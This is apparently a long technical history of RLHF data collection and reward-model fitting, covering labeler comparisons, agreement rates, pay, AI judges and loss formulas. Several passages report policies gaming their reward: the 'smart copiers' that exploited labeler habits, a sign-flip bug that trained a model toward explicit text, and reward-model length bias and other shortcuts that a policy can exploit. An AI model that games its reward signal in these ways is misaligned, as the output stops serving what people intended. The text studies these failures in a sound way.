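More recent work has tested the question on language models by giving them many attempts at each problem. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue, Zhiqi Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual puzzles. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models solved more problems when given hundreds. Training had made good solutions more frequent without widening the range of problems the models could solve. Mingjie Liu, Shizhe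 Diao and colleagues found the opposite in *ProRL* (2025), after training for longer on a wider mix of tasks. Their model solved some problems that the starting model failed on every attempt.

Both studies used rewards from automatic checks of the answer, so they are only indirect evidence about RLHF. They suggest that the amount and variety of training determine whether reinforcement learning goes beyond its starting model. InstructGPT's run was short, and the KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point. OpenAI's description therefore probably fits InstructGPT well, but it should not be extended to reinforcement learning in general.

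## Collecting comparisons of text

People take far longer to choose between two responses from a language model than the three to five seconds they took to choose between two video clips in 2017. Stiennon and colleagues used thousands of hours of labeler time for about 65,000 comparisons of summaries, which is at least roughly two minutes each. A labeler has to read the whole original post before judging either summary, and OpenAI looked for ways to get more information, and more reliable information, from that reading time.

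### How many responses to show

Ziegler and colleagues showed the labeler four responses at once, so that the labeler had to read the prompt only once. The labeler picked the best response and did not rank the other three.

Stiennon and colleagues went back to comparing pairs but collected more information about each pair. The labeler first read the two summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The labeler then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.

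For InstructGPT, labelers saw between four and nine responses to each prompt. They gave each response a score from 1 to 7 and answered questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Then they ranked all of the responses, with ties allowed. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,207 training prompts produced between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs before OpenAI removed the ties. To judge 36 pairs separately, a labeler would have to read 72 responses and return to the prompt for each pair.

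The pairs overlap, however, so they carry less information than unrelated pairs could. One comparison gives at most one bit, choosing the best of four texts gives at most two, and ranking nine gives at most about 18.5, about half of the 36 bits that 36 unrelated comparisons could give.

Labelers in 2017 could reject a pair of clips by answering "can't tell". Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) surveyed 95 papers in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* and found that most text projects gave people no way to reject every response. They consider this a particular problem for judging harm, where even the better of two responses may be unacceptable.

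### Comparisons instead of scores

A score can in principle give more information than a choice, and Ziegler and colleagues began by asking for ratings from 1 to 10. Careful labelers often ranked responses in the same order but used different parts of the scale, so the researchers had to convert the scores before combining them. Many scores also clustered around a few values, such as 7 and 8, so a labeler who gave those scores without much thought could pass the quality checks. The scale also drifted because labelers adjusted to the improving policy's better responses, much as Knox and Stone's trainers had raised their standards in Tetris.

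The researchers switched to choices, which had been almost as useful as exact scores in their tests on artificial tasks. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed, and Kirk and colleagues cite two studies from 2017 and 2018, by Carolin Lawrence and others, in which scores were more useful than comparisons. OpenAI switched largely for practical reasons to do with checking hired labelers' work, so scores could still be useful when they come from people whose judgement is already trusted.

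### Asking while the policy trains

The endless Pong rallies of 2017 had shown the danger of asking every question at the start, so Ziegler and colleagues built an online system for text. Before the policy wrote its nth response, the system required this many answers from labelers:

N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/T)²)

Here N₀ is the number of answers collected before training, N is the final total and T is the number of responses in a full run, two million. Most of the questions come early in the schedule. By halfway through the run, labelers had to have provided three quarters of the answers that remained to be collected when it began. Training paused if they fell behind. The system trained a reward model before the first response and retrained it 19 times during the run, each time starting from the pretrained model and using all the answers collected so far.

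Online collection seemed to help with summaries. People preferred the online policy to one trained only on comparisons of GPT-2's original output for 64 percent of Reddit posts (the paper's introduction gives 71 percent) and 65 percent of news articles. But the researchers warn that results varied considerably from run to run, and repeating runs with human labelers was expensive.

The system was also hard to work with. Data collection, reward model training and policy training ran together, so a bug in one stopped all three, and the researchers could often find a fault only by running one piece alone. Quality control suffered most. Scale AI, the company that supplied the labelers, mixed in test questions on which several trusted labelers had agreed, and it removed freelancers who did badly on them. The test questions all showed text from the original GPT-2, so labelers could tell them from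 the real ones once the policy had changed. By the time Scale identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that person's answers.

During one overnight training run, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy kept writing natural English but was trained to produce the text that labelers liked least. Labelers had been instructed to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the policy soon produced nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested letting any labeler halt a run, just as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop the line.

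### The smart copiers

The more serious failure was that the policy mostly copied whole sentences, 71 percent of the time on Reddit and 98 percent on news. With 60,000 answers from labelers, its summaries beat the human-written ones for 96 percent of Reddit posts and 84 percent of news articles, by majority vote of three labelers. Ziegler and colleagues found these win rates worrying, and they saw the copying when they looked at the summaries.

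"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" called the models "smart copiers" because they chose what to copy. The trained policy's summaries opened with the first three words of the source for 28 percent of all Reddit posts, but for only 0.2 percent of posts that began with a word like "hi" or "so". The policy may not have learned to skip such openings from the labelers, since GPT-2 also skipped them before it was trained on their comparisons. Labelers preferred a copy of the source's first three sentences to the trained policy's summary for 55 percent of Reddit posts and 60 percent of news articles.

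The instructions partly explain this. Labelers were told to mark a summary down for containing information that wasn't in the text, but they were told nothing about copying. GPT-2 sometimes copied a sentence, labelers chose it because it was accurate, and training made copying more common. But that doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that labelers were judging by a different standard from the one the researchers had intended. Labelers could work faster by mainly looking for copying, because they could check a copied sentence by finding it in the source. The online system had made such habits hard to catch.

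This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, for example by timing labelers or asking how they decided. In 2020, labelers again preferred a news article's first three sentences to its human-written summary. Stiennon and colleagues reread the 20 of 143 cases in which the copied sentences had scored at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. In 13 of them the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information not in the article. The human-written summaries were highlights from news websites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. So at least for news, some of the 84 percent in 2019 was probably a fair judgment of poor summaries.

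### Batches and closer contact

Ziegler and colleagues blamed the quality of their data and proposed collecting it in batches. In this method, researchers collect a large set of comparisons, train a reward model, freeze it, train a policy on it, and only then collect comparisons of the new policy's output. They can spend as long as they need on each stage and check the comparisons before using them.

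In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained successive reward models on about 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000 comparisons, each set including all the earlier ones. In the final set, fewer than a quarter of the comparisons involved a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The rest used summaries from supervised models, the best of many samples from those models, and the Reddit posters' own summaries. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT also showed responses from supervised models. The text projects therefore followed the lesson of Pong only loosely. This probably worked because a policy that starts from a good model, with a KL penalty for moving away from it, stays fairly close to text that labelers have already judged.

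The researchers also worked much more closely with labelers. They first did many comparisons themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few early hires. New labelers went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had picked and why. After training, the researchers kept in touch with them through a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls. Between 10 and 20 percent of each labeler's questions came from a common pool, so the researchers could see who disagreed with whom. They dismissed the weakest performers. They paid by the hour, not by the comparison, so labelers gained nothing directly by rushing, although new labelers still had to reach a minimum speed.

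Most batches repeated one kind of comparison, between a supervised model's summaries and the human-written ones, as a check for drifting standards. The preference rate stayed about the same throughout.

The resulting policies no longer relied on copying, but it is impossible to say how much batch collection contributed, because between 2019 and 2020 the researchers also changed the instructions, the supervision of labelers, the choice of posts, the size of the models and the starting policy. The starting policy alone could explain much of the change, since even in 2019 the policies that started from a supervised model copied far less.

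Filtering the answers more strictly made the reward model less accurate. This happened both when the researchers left out comparisons that labelers had felt unsure about and when they left out all the work of labelers who often disagreed with them.

### How often people agree

Researchers usually check this kind of data by measuring how often people agree, because there is no answer key. The agreement rates published in 2019 and 2020 measure different things, so the much higher 2020 rates don't by themselves show an improvement. In 2019, two people agreed if they picked the same response out of four, which happens 25 percent of the time by chance. The 2020 rates are for pairs, where two people agree by chance 50 percent of the time.

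The last column of the table adjusts for this by giving the agreement above chance as a percentage of the maximum possible, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 100 means perfect agreement.

| Task | Judges | Options | Agreement | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy continuations, 2019 | Two labelers | 4 | 38% | 17 |
| Happy continuations, 2019 | Two authors | 4 | 62% | 49 |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | Two labelers | 4 | 46% | 28 |
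| Reddit summaries, 2019 | Author and labeler | 4 | 38% | 17 |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | Two authors | 4 | 61% | 48 |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Two labelers | 2 | 72% | 44 |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Researcher and labeler | 2 | 73% | 46 |
| Instructions, 2022 | Two labelers | 2 | 73% | 45 |

Even the adjusted figures are only roughly comparable, because picking the best of four responses depends on the closest comparison, while judging every pair includes easy ones too. Suppose that two of the four responses are equally good and the other two are clearly worse, one more so than the other. Two careful judges would pick the same winner only half the time, but they would agree on about 92 percent of the six pairs.

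With that caution, the adjusted figures suggest that labelers in 2020 agreed about as well as the researchers had in 2019. Training and contact seem to have brought labelers up to the researchers' level of consistency without raising anyone much above it. In 2019, labelers agreed with one another about Reddit summaries more often than they agreed with the researchers. That fits the idea that labelers shared a standard the researchers did not, though the sample was only 100 questions.

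In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues estimated that labelers agreed with researchers on 73 percent of comparisons across the whole training set. The often-quoted figure of 77 percent covers only comparisons between two summaries from one supervised model, on which researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65 percent for the least skilled labelers on the hardest comparisons to 85 percent for the most skilled on the easiest. After discussing a comparison, researchers agreed 95 percent of the time, so much of the disagreement came from things that one person had noticed and the other had missed.

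The majority answer from three labelers matched the researchers' answer 77 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for one labeler on the same questions. The project still usually collected one answer per comparison, because three answers to one question cost as much as one answer to each of three questions.

### Labelers and prompts for InstructGPT

People comparing responses to requests from the public sometimes have to judge offensive speech or dangerous advice, which rarely comes up in comparing summaries. Ouyang and colleagues therefore screened applicants before hiring about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the researchers looked for about 75 percent agreement with their own flags and rankings. Applicants also wrote answers to delicate prompts, for which the researchers looked for a score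 of 6 out of 7. The researchers could not legally hire by demographic group, so they asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about.

The labelers who passed the screening test were no more consistent than those who had not taken it. They agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a second set of labelers who had not taken the test and produced no training data. The test was meant to find people who noticed harmful text, and agreement between labelers is a poor measure of that.

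Customers wrote 26,584 of the prompts used for comparisons, and labelers wrote 6,623. OpenAI notified customers in its web interface that it might train on what they wrote. It left out prompts sent by finished products that customers had built on its models, because consent was harder to obtain there. It took at most 200 prompts from any one user and removed personal details. Forty-six percent of the requests were for generated text such as a story or an advertisement, 12 percent were open questions, and 11 percent were for brainstorming.

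Labelers saw only the prompt, so they had to guess what the customer wanted and skip requests that were too unclear. When a helpful answer would be false or harmful, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first while collecting training data. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases, calling these "what we really care about".

OpenAI therefore ranked values in one order when training the model and in another when testing it. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the alternative, teaching the model to refuse some requests, raised questions they were not ready to settle. Different products carry different risks, and a model that learns to refuse may also turn down harmless requests. The drawback was that InstructGPT usually did what it was told. When asked to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3.

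OpenAI also told labelers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and the researchers suspect this is why InstructGPT hedged so much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to say.

### Whose preferences the model learns

In the 2020 summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments", and they hired labelers because they could not do all the comparisons themselves. They added that using their own judgments as the standard would be wrong for tasks where people disagree about the right behaviour, and that developers should then hire labelers from the affected groups.

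Training InstructGPT was such a task, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge how far it fell short. Labelers made the comparisons, but the researchers wrote the instructions, settled doubtful cases and hired labelers partly for agreeing with them. Customers decided what the prompts were about. Most of them came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own staff, and what a customer wants may differ from what is good for the people who use the customer's product. Of the nineteen labelers who answered a survey about themselves, three quarters were under 35 and almost nine in ten had a degree. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 percent each, followed by American, at 17 percent.

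Some evidence suggests that the model learned more than the quirks of these people. The second set of labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first. The researchers also divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for the groups they were trained on. But both sets of labelers came from the same two suppliers and did the same job, so the tests are weak evidence about people with very different views. And because most comparisons had only one labeler, OpenAI usually couldn't see where people disagreed or decide whose view should count for more.

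Kirk and colleagues find the same pattern across the field. Almost all the projects they reviewed hired crowdworkers, and in at least 13 the authors did some of the work themselves, such as writing prompts or evaluating results. In many papers, the researchers aimed for "high-quality" text without asking whether people agree on what that means.

### Pay and working conditions

OpenAI published little about the working conditions of the people who compared responses. Stiennon and colleagues say they paid labelers by the hour, and they thank more than 30 of them by name, but neither their paper nor the InstructGPT paper gives the rate. In the InstructGPT paper's survey of labelers, 17 of the 19 respondents said the pay was fair and none said it was unfair, while about a third found the work repetitive. The survey was anonymous, but it was voluntary, the employer ran it, and fewer than half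 of the labelers answered.

The best-known report about labeling for OpenAI is *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), published in January 2023. It describes about three dozen employees of the outsourcing company Sama who labeled passages about violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, starting in November 2021. OpenAI used the labels to build a detector of toxic text, which it later added to ChatGPT and also used to help clean training data. The workers did not compare a model's responses, and their labels did not train a reward model.

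According to Perrigo, these workers took home $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50. Three of them said they were expected to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and all four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. Sama disputed some of this, putting the number of passages at 70 and the pay at $1.46 to $3.74 an hour, and said licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. Sama ended the contracts eight months early, after a pilot project in which it collected violent and sexual images for OpenAI, some of them illegal. One of the workers, Richard Mathenge, later told TIME that they had been "dealing with serious trauma". In May 2023, Mathenge was among 150 African AI workers who voted to form a union.

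People who compare responses can also encounter disturbing text. Labelers marked 7 percent of the InstructGPT comparison prompts as sensitive, which is one reason for the screening test. But that is much less than a full shift of such material, and the Kenyan report is not evidence about how OpenAI treated the people whose comparisons trained InstructGPT.

### AI judges

A language model can read a prompt and several responses in seconds, and developers soon began using models as labelers. Kirk and colleagues describe an early case, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Yuntao Bai, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). People wrote a list of principles, and a model applied them to decide which of two responses was less harmful. People still compared responses for helpfulness.

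In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Harrison Lee, Samrat Phatale and colleagues at Google trained one policy on human comparisons of the Reddit summaries that OpenAI had used, and another on a language model's comparisons. People preferred the first policy's summaries to a supervised model's 73 percent of the time, and the second policy's 71 percent of the time. They were evenly split when they compared the two policies' summaries with each other. Summaries are a fairly easy case, though, because everything needed to judge them is in the original post.

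AI judges also agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85 percent of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 81 percent. But when GPT-4 compared pairs of similar answers, it gave the same verdict in both orders only 65 percent of the time.

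By 2025 some leading developers were also using models to compare responses for general helpfulness. To train the reward model for helpfulness in DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 66,000 pairs that another of its models had judged. That model judged each pair four times, with the order of the responses varied to cancel out the bias Zheng and colleagues had measured. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, also from 2025, compared its own responses against written criteria during training. In January 2026 Anthropic wrote that its model Claude used the company's published constitution to rank possible responses, as training data for later versions. For mathematics and programming, many developers now use programs to check answers, which removes the need for comparisons.

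AI judges have not entirely replaced people. In 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia released HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons by human labelers, covering programming, science and many languages. Developers rarely publish what share of their comparisons comes from people, so outsiders can't tell exactly how far AI judges have replaced them. The clearest change is that people now more often write the criteria and check the judge than compare every pair. This gives even more influence to whoever writes the criteria. The judge itself has usually learned from earlier labelers' choices.

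## Fitting the reward model

The 2017 reward model scored every step of play, and a clip's score was the sum of its steps' scores. Reward models for text give one score to a whole response, based on both the prompt and the response. Ziegler and colleagues introduced this form without arguing for it, but it suits writing because the value of a sentence depends on the sentences around it. A summary that states its main point twice is worse than one that states it once, but scoring each sentence separately and adding the scores would credit the point twice.

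The network is a language model with a new last layer, which produces a single number instead of a probability for every possible next token. The network computes this number at each token, but only the last one is used as the score. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt the 2020 summarizer with openly available models and took the score at the special token that marks the end of a text. In one example, the output was −4.87 at the first token of a summary and 0.65 at the end marker. Training only corrects the number at the end, so the earlier ones are meaningless, and a response that breaks off without an end marker has no valid score.

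A text policy may generate hundreds of tokens before it receives a single score, and that score doesn't show which parts of the response raised or lowered it. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists this sparse feedback among the limitations of RLHF.

### Three losses

All the text projects kept the 2017 formula for turning scores into predicted choices, but replaced a clip's total score with r(x, y), the score of response y to prompt x. Their losses differ because their labelers answered different questions.

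For the 2019 project, labelers chose the best of four responses. If y_b is their choice, the loss in Ziegler and colleagues' paper is

loss = E[log(exp r(x, y_b) / Σ exp r(x, yᵢ))]

where E is the average over all the answers and the sum Σ runs over the four responses. The fraction is the predicted probability of the labeler's choice. The paper leaves out a minus sign, and minimising the formula as printed would push the chosen response's score down. With the sign restored, the loss shrinks as the chosen response's score rises above the others.

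Stiennon and colleagues had pairs, so they needed only the difference between two scores:

loss = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

Here y_w is the preferred summary, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns the difference between their rewards into a probability.

InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine responses. Ouyang and colleagues applied the pairwise loss to every pair in a ranking of K responses and divided by the number of pairs, K(K − 1)/2:

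loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

The division keeps a prompt with nine responses from counting more than a prompt with four.

Suppose a labeler ranks four responses from best to worst, and the reward model scores them 1.2, 0.4, −0.1 and −0.5, in that order. The ranking contains six pairs.

| Pair | Difference in score | Predicted chance of the labeler's choice | Loss |
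|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 1st and 3rd | 1.3 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| 1st and 4th | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| 2nd and 3rd | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 2nd and 4th | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| 3rd and 4th | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The mean loss is 0.35, compared with 0.69 for a model that gave all four responses the same score. Most of the loss comes from pairs of responses that are adjacent in the ranking, because the model's scores for them are closest together.

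If the labeler had only picked the best response, as in 2019, the loss on the same scores would be 0.64. Swapping the scores of the second and fourth responses would not change that loss, because it doesn't depend on the order of the three responses that weren't picked. The same swap would raise the ranking loss from 0.35 to 0.65. Training on full rankings therefore corrects mistakes in the order of mediocre and bad responses, which training on only the best choice cannot detect.

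### Why shuffled pairs caused overfitting

Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight of the 36 pairs, so one pass uses the same response for up to eight separate updates, much like eight passes through a dataset without repeats. The network can start to memorise particular responses and how they ranked, without learning what made them good.

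The solution was to treat all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element. The 36 pairs then contributed to one update, and training did not use that ranking again. This also saved computation, because the network scored each of the nine responses once instead of once per comparison. With this change, the reward model predicted held-out choices much better. Each batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons, so the 33,207 training prompts gave about 520 updates.

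Text reward models are generally very sensitive to repeated passes through the training data. Ouyang and colleagues report that changing the learning rate by up to 50 percent made little difference, while a second pass quickly caused overfitting. The 2019 and 2020 projects also stopped after one pass. The 2017 project instead trained its Atari reward model in a continuous loop over stored comparisons and penalised large weights to limit memorising.

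### What the text projects dropped

The 2017 method averaged three reward models. The text papers describe no such ensemble and do not explain its absence, though the computation needed to run several large networks is a likely reason. Stiennon and colleagues trained between three and ten versions of each reward model, because the order of the data and the random initialization of the last layer affected the results. They kept only the version that did best on held-out comparisons.

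Without an ensemble, researchers could no longer choose questions by looking for disagreement between models. This mattered little, since the 2017 tests had found no reliable benefit from this. Ziegler and colleagues pointed out that collecting data in batches would suit other ways of picking informative questions, but left these for later. In 2020 the researchers had no systematic plan for which models' summaries to compare and chose what seemed best at the time. They thought a simpler, more systematic approach would probably have worked too.

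The allowance for a 10 percent chance of a random answer also disappeared, again with no reason given in descriptions of the method. This allowance probably mattered less for text. Labelers disagree on more than a quarter of text comparisons, so a well-fitted model rarely gives either answer a probability high enough for a labeler's mistake to do much harm. With a single pass through the data, each mistake also affects only one update.

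### Starting point, zero point and size

The text projects also added things that the small networks of 2017 did not need or could not have.

| Project | Starting point | Parameters | What scores zero on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Random network | At most a few hundred thousand | The model's own predictions |
| Ziegler and colleagues | The language model that the policy also starts from | 774 million | That language model's responses |
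| Stiennon and colleagues | Supervised summarizer | 1.3 or 6.7 billion | Human-written summaries |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3, further trained on public language datasets | 6 billion | Labelers' demonstrations |

The reward model starts from a language model because it has to understand language, and tens of thousands of comparisons are far too few to teach it that. Ziegler and colleagues also tried using one network for both the policy and the reward model, hoping that joint training would keep the reward model strong enough to resist exploitation by the policy. Joint training failed because the policy trained on two million responses and the reward model on at most 60,000 answers. The reward model would have needed many passes through its data to keep up, and it would have overfitted.

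The reward model's starting point seems to matter little. In the main text of the InstructGPT paper, the reward model starts from the supervised model, but according to an appendix, the final one started from a version of GPT-3 trained on nine public datasets for tasks such as answering questions about a passage. The researchers say they chose this version mostly for historical reasons and found similar results with plain GPT-3 or the supervised model.

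As in 2017, comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the researchers had to choose a zero point. In 2020 and 2022 they shifted the scores after training so that human-written text averaged zero. A positive score then means that a response scored higher than the average human example. The shift doesn't change the gaps between scores, which still predict labelers' preferences. For example, Stiennon and colleagues had excluded very short and very long human summaries from their data, and they later found that the excluded ones scored on average more than 0.5 lower. A gap of 0.5 corresponds to about a 62 percent chance that a labeler would prefer the higher-scoring summary.

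This shift sets only the overall average of the scores. Labelers never compared responses to different prompts, so the scores for one prompt could all be 5 points higher without changing the loss. A score of 2 for a poem and 1 for a recipe is therefore weak evidence that the poem is better. In the 2017 comparisons, the two clips usually began from different states, so the comparisons linked scores across situations.

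Stiennon and colleagues used reward models of the same size as their policies. Ouyang and colleagues instead used one 6-billion-parameter reward model to train InstructGPT policies of every size, including the one with 175 billion parameters. They report that a 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out data, but its training was less stable. That made it a poor starting point for PPO's value function, which begins as a copy of the reward model. Using it would also have greatly increased the compute needed to train the policy. In early experiments, policies trained with the smaller reward model were equally good. The reasons for choosing the smaller model concern stability and compute, so they don't settle whether judging a response is easier than writing one.

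### Summed reward or regret

All of these losses assume that people choose according to a hidden score. Chaudhari and colleagues stress that any such method has to assume how a person's goal affects their answers, and that the Bradley–Terry formula is only one option. For clips, the 2017 paper also assumed that the hidden score is the total reward the person sees in the clip.

Brad Knox, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues disputed this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). Their co-authors included Peter Stone, with whom Knox had created TAMER. They proposed that people judge how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour, which they call regret. In a predictable environment, the regret of a clip is

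regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

where R is the reward within the clip and V is the most reward an ideal agent could still collect from a given state. People should prefer the clip with less regret.

Suppose a robot in a maze loses one point per step until it finds the exit. Two clips begin 40 steps from the exit. In the first the robot walks 15 steps towards the exit, and in the second it walks 15 steps away. Both clips total −15, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will choose at random, but almost anyone would choose the first. The first clip has a regret of −40 − (−15 − 25) = 0, and the second has a regret of −40 − (−15 − 55) = 30.

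Knox and colleagues collected people's choices between clips from a simple delivery game on a grid. Regret predicted the choices better than summed reward did, and reward functions fitted on the assumption that people choose by regret led to better policies. The researchers also proved that unlimited choices based on regret are enough to recover a reward function with the right optimal behaviour, which is not always true of choices based on summed reward. But computing regret requires knowing the best possible behaviour, which depends on the reward function being learned.

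The human answers from the Atari projects fit both views to some extent. Christiano and colleagues told labelers to "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", in effect asking them to add up visible reward. But labelers in the 2018 project valued hitting the ball in Pong above scoring. The regret model would predict this, since a hit earns no points but avoids a mistake. The dispute does not affect the many runs with simulated answers, because a program chose clips by their summed reward.

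A follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), examines what happens if people choose between clips based on regret but researchers fit the summed-reward model anyway. The network then learns roughly how much worse each action is than the best one. If researchers avoid one known pitfall, this usually works well as a reward because it gives immediate feedback on every action. That may help explain why the 2017 method succeeded with human labelers even if its assumption was wrong.

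The move to text happened to remove the problem, because the two models make the same prediction for a whole response to a single prompt. Both responses begin from the same prompt, so V(start) is the same for both and cancels out. The episode ends with the response, so V(end) is zero. Only the difference between the two scores remains, which the text losses already use.

The same problem arises in conversation, where a response also affects later turns. A clarifying question may be worth little by itself but lead to a much better answer. If labelers give the question credit for that, its score already includes the expected benefit, and a policy can sensibly maximise the score one turn at a time. Training on single turns will undervalue such questions if labelers judge only the text they see. Only 8.4 percent of the customer prompts for InstructGPT's comparisons were chat, so the problem mattered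 less for InstructGPT than it would for ChatGPT.

### How well the scores predict people's choices

To measure the value of more data and larger models, Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons added only a little over three points, though collecting the extra comparisons took most of the project's labeling time. Huang and colleagues found a similar benefit from size. Their models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters reached accuracies of 62.8, 66.9 and 68.9 percent, a gain of about two points per doubling.

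Most of the errors came on pairs of summaries that labelers found close. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was right about 59 percent of the time when labelers gave answers near the middle of their nine-point scale, and 77 to 80 percent of the time at the two ends. The scale ran from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other, so a 1 almost certainly means the labeler was sure. Huang and colleagues read a 1 as very low confidence and were puzzled by the high accuracy there.

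InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of their training labelers 72.4 percent of the time, and those of other labelers slightly less often. The training labelers agreed with one another at almost the same rate, but a model may be able to predict a labeler's choices more often than labelers agree. Suppose each labeler independently gives the majority's answer 84 percent of the time. Two labelers will then agree on about 73 percent of pairs, but a model that always gives the majority's answer will match a single labeler 84 percent of the time. The limit on a model's accuracy would be as low as 73 percent only if labelers all agreed on some pairs and guessed on the rest.

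In 2020 results on summaries from the smaller supervised model, labelers agreed with each other 68.6 percent of the time, with the larger reward model 70.8 percent, and with the majority view of several other labelers 74.4 percent. The reward model thus predicted a labeler's choice about as well as a second labeler could, but probably not as well as a group, which suggests it had some room to improve.

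Accuracy also depends on which model wrote the summaries being judged. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with labelers on 69.7 percent of pairs from the supervised model of the same size, but on only 62.3 percent of pairs from the policy after reinforcement learning. Labelers' agreement with one another fell by a similar amount. The reward model was therefore less reliable on the kind of text it had to score late in policy training. On news articles, which it had never trained on, it agreed with labelers 66.5 percent of the time, almost matching their agreement with one another.

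### Edited summaries and shortcuts

Average accuracy doesn't show what a reward model has learned, so Stiennon and colleagues tested theirs on edited summaries. They asked labelers to improve summaries with the smallest possible edits, then checked whether the reward models scored the new versions higher. They also swapped the roles of the people in a summary, which changes its meaning but hardly any of its words.

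| Test | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the improved summary | 79.4% | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| Prefers the original to swapped roles | 92.9% | 97.2% | Not reported |
| Prefers the improved summary when the edit shortened it | Not reported in the main text | 62.6% | 76.4% |

The swapped roles are good evidence that the models respond to meaning, because swapping roles would barely change a score based on word overlap. The last row shows a bias towards length, since the larger model often scored the longer version higher even when a labeler had improved the summary by cutting it. People also favoured shortened versions less often than lengthened ones, so the model seems to have learned a human tendency and exaggerated it.

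Other tests exposed odder shortcuts. The larger model preferred a post's title to the same title written twice only 58.4 percent of the time, compared with 84.6 percent for the smaller model. The researchers also added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. The smaller model preferred the version with the pointless question about two thirds of the time, while the larger model usually rejected it. About two thirds of the posts in the dataset concerned relationships, and many of those ask for advice, so the smaller model had probably learned to expect the question everywhere. Mistakes like these have little effect on average accuracy because people and supervised models rarely write such summaries, but they matter more when a policy is trained to raise the score and can learn to write them.

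### Evidence from 2025

Later reward models learn from much more data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Chris Yuhao Liu, Liang Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million pairs that people and language models selected together, about 400 times as many comparisons as the 2020 project had. On release, the best model scored highest on seven reward-model benchmarks, ahead of models many times larger. In 2020, doubling the model's size helped more than doubling the data, but these results suggest that enough well-chosen data can make up for a large difference in size.

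Reward models still make many errors on harder tests. On most questions in *RewardBench 2* (Saumya Malik, Valentina Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model must pick the one good response out of four. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the first version. Part of the drop comes from the format, because guessing is right half the time with two responses and a quarter of the time with four. Scores predicted well how useful a reward model would be for choosing the best of several finished responses. They were less reliable for reinforcement learning, where a high-scoring reward model could do badly if it came from a different family of language models than the policy. OpenAI's reward models and policies had come from the same families.

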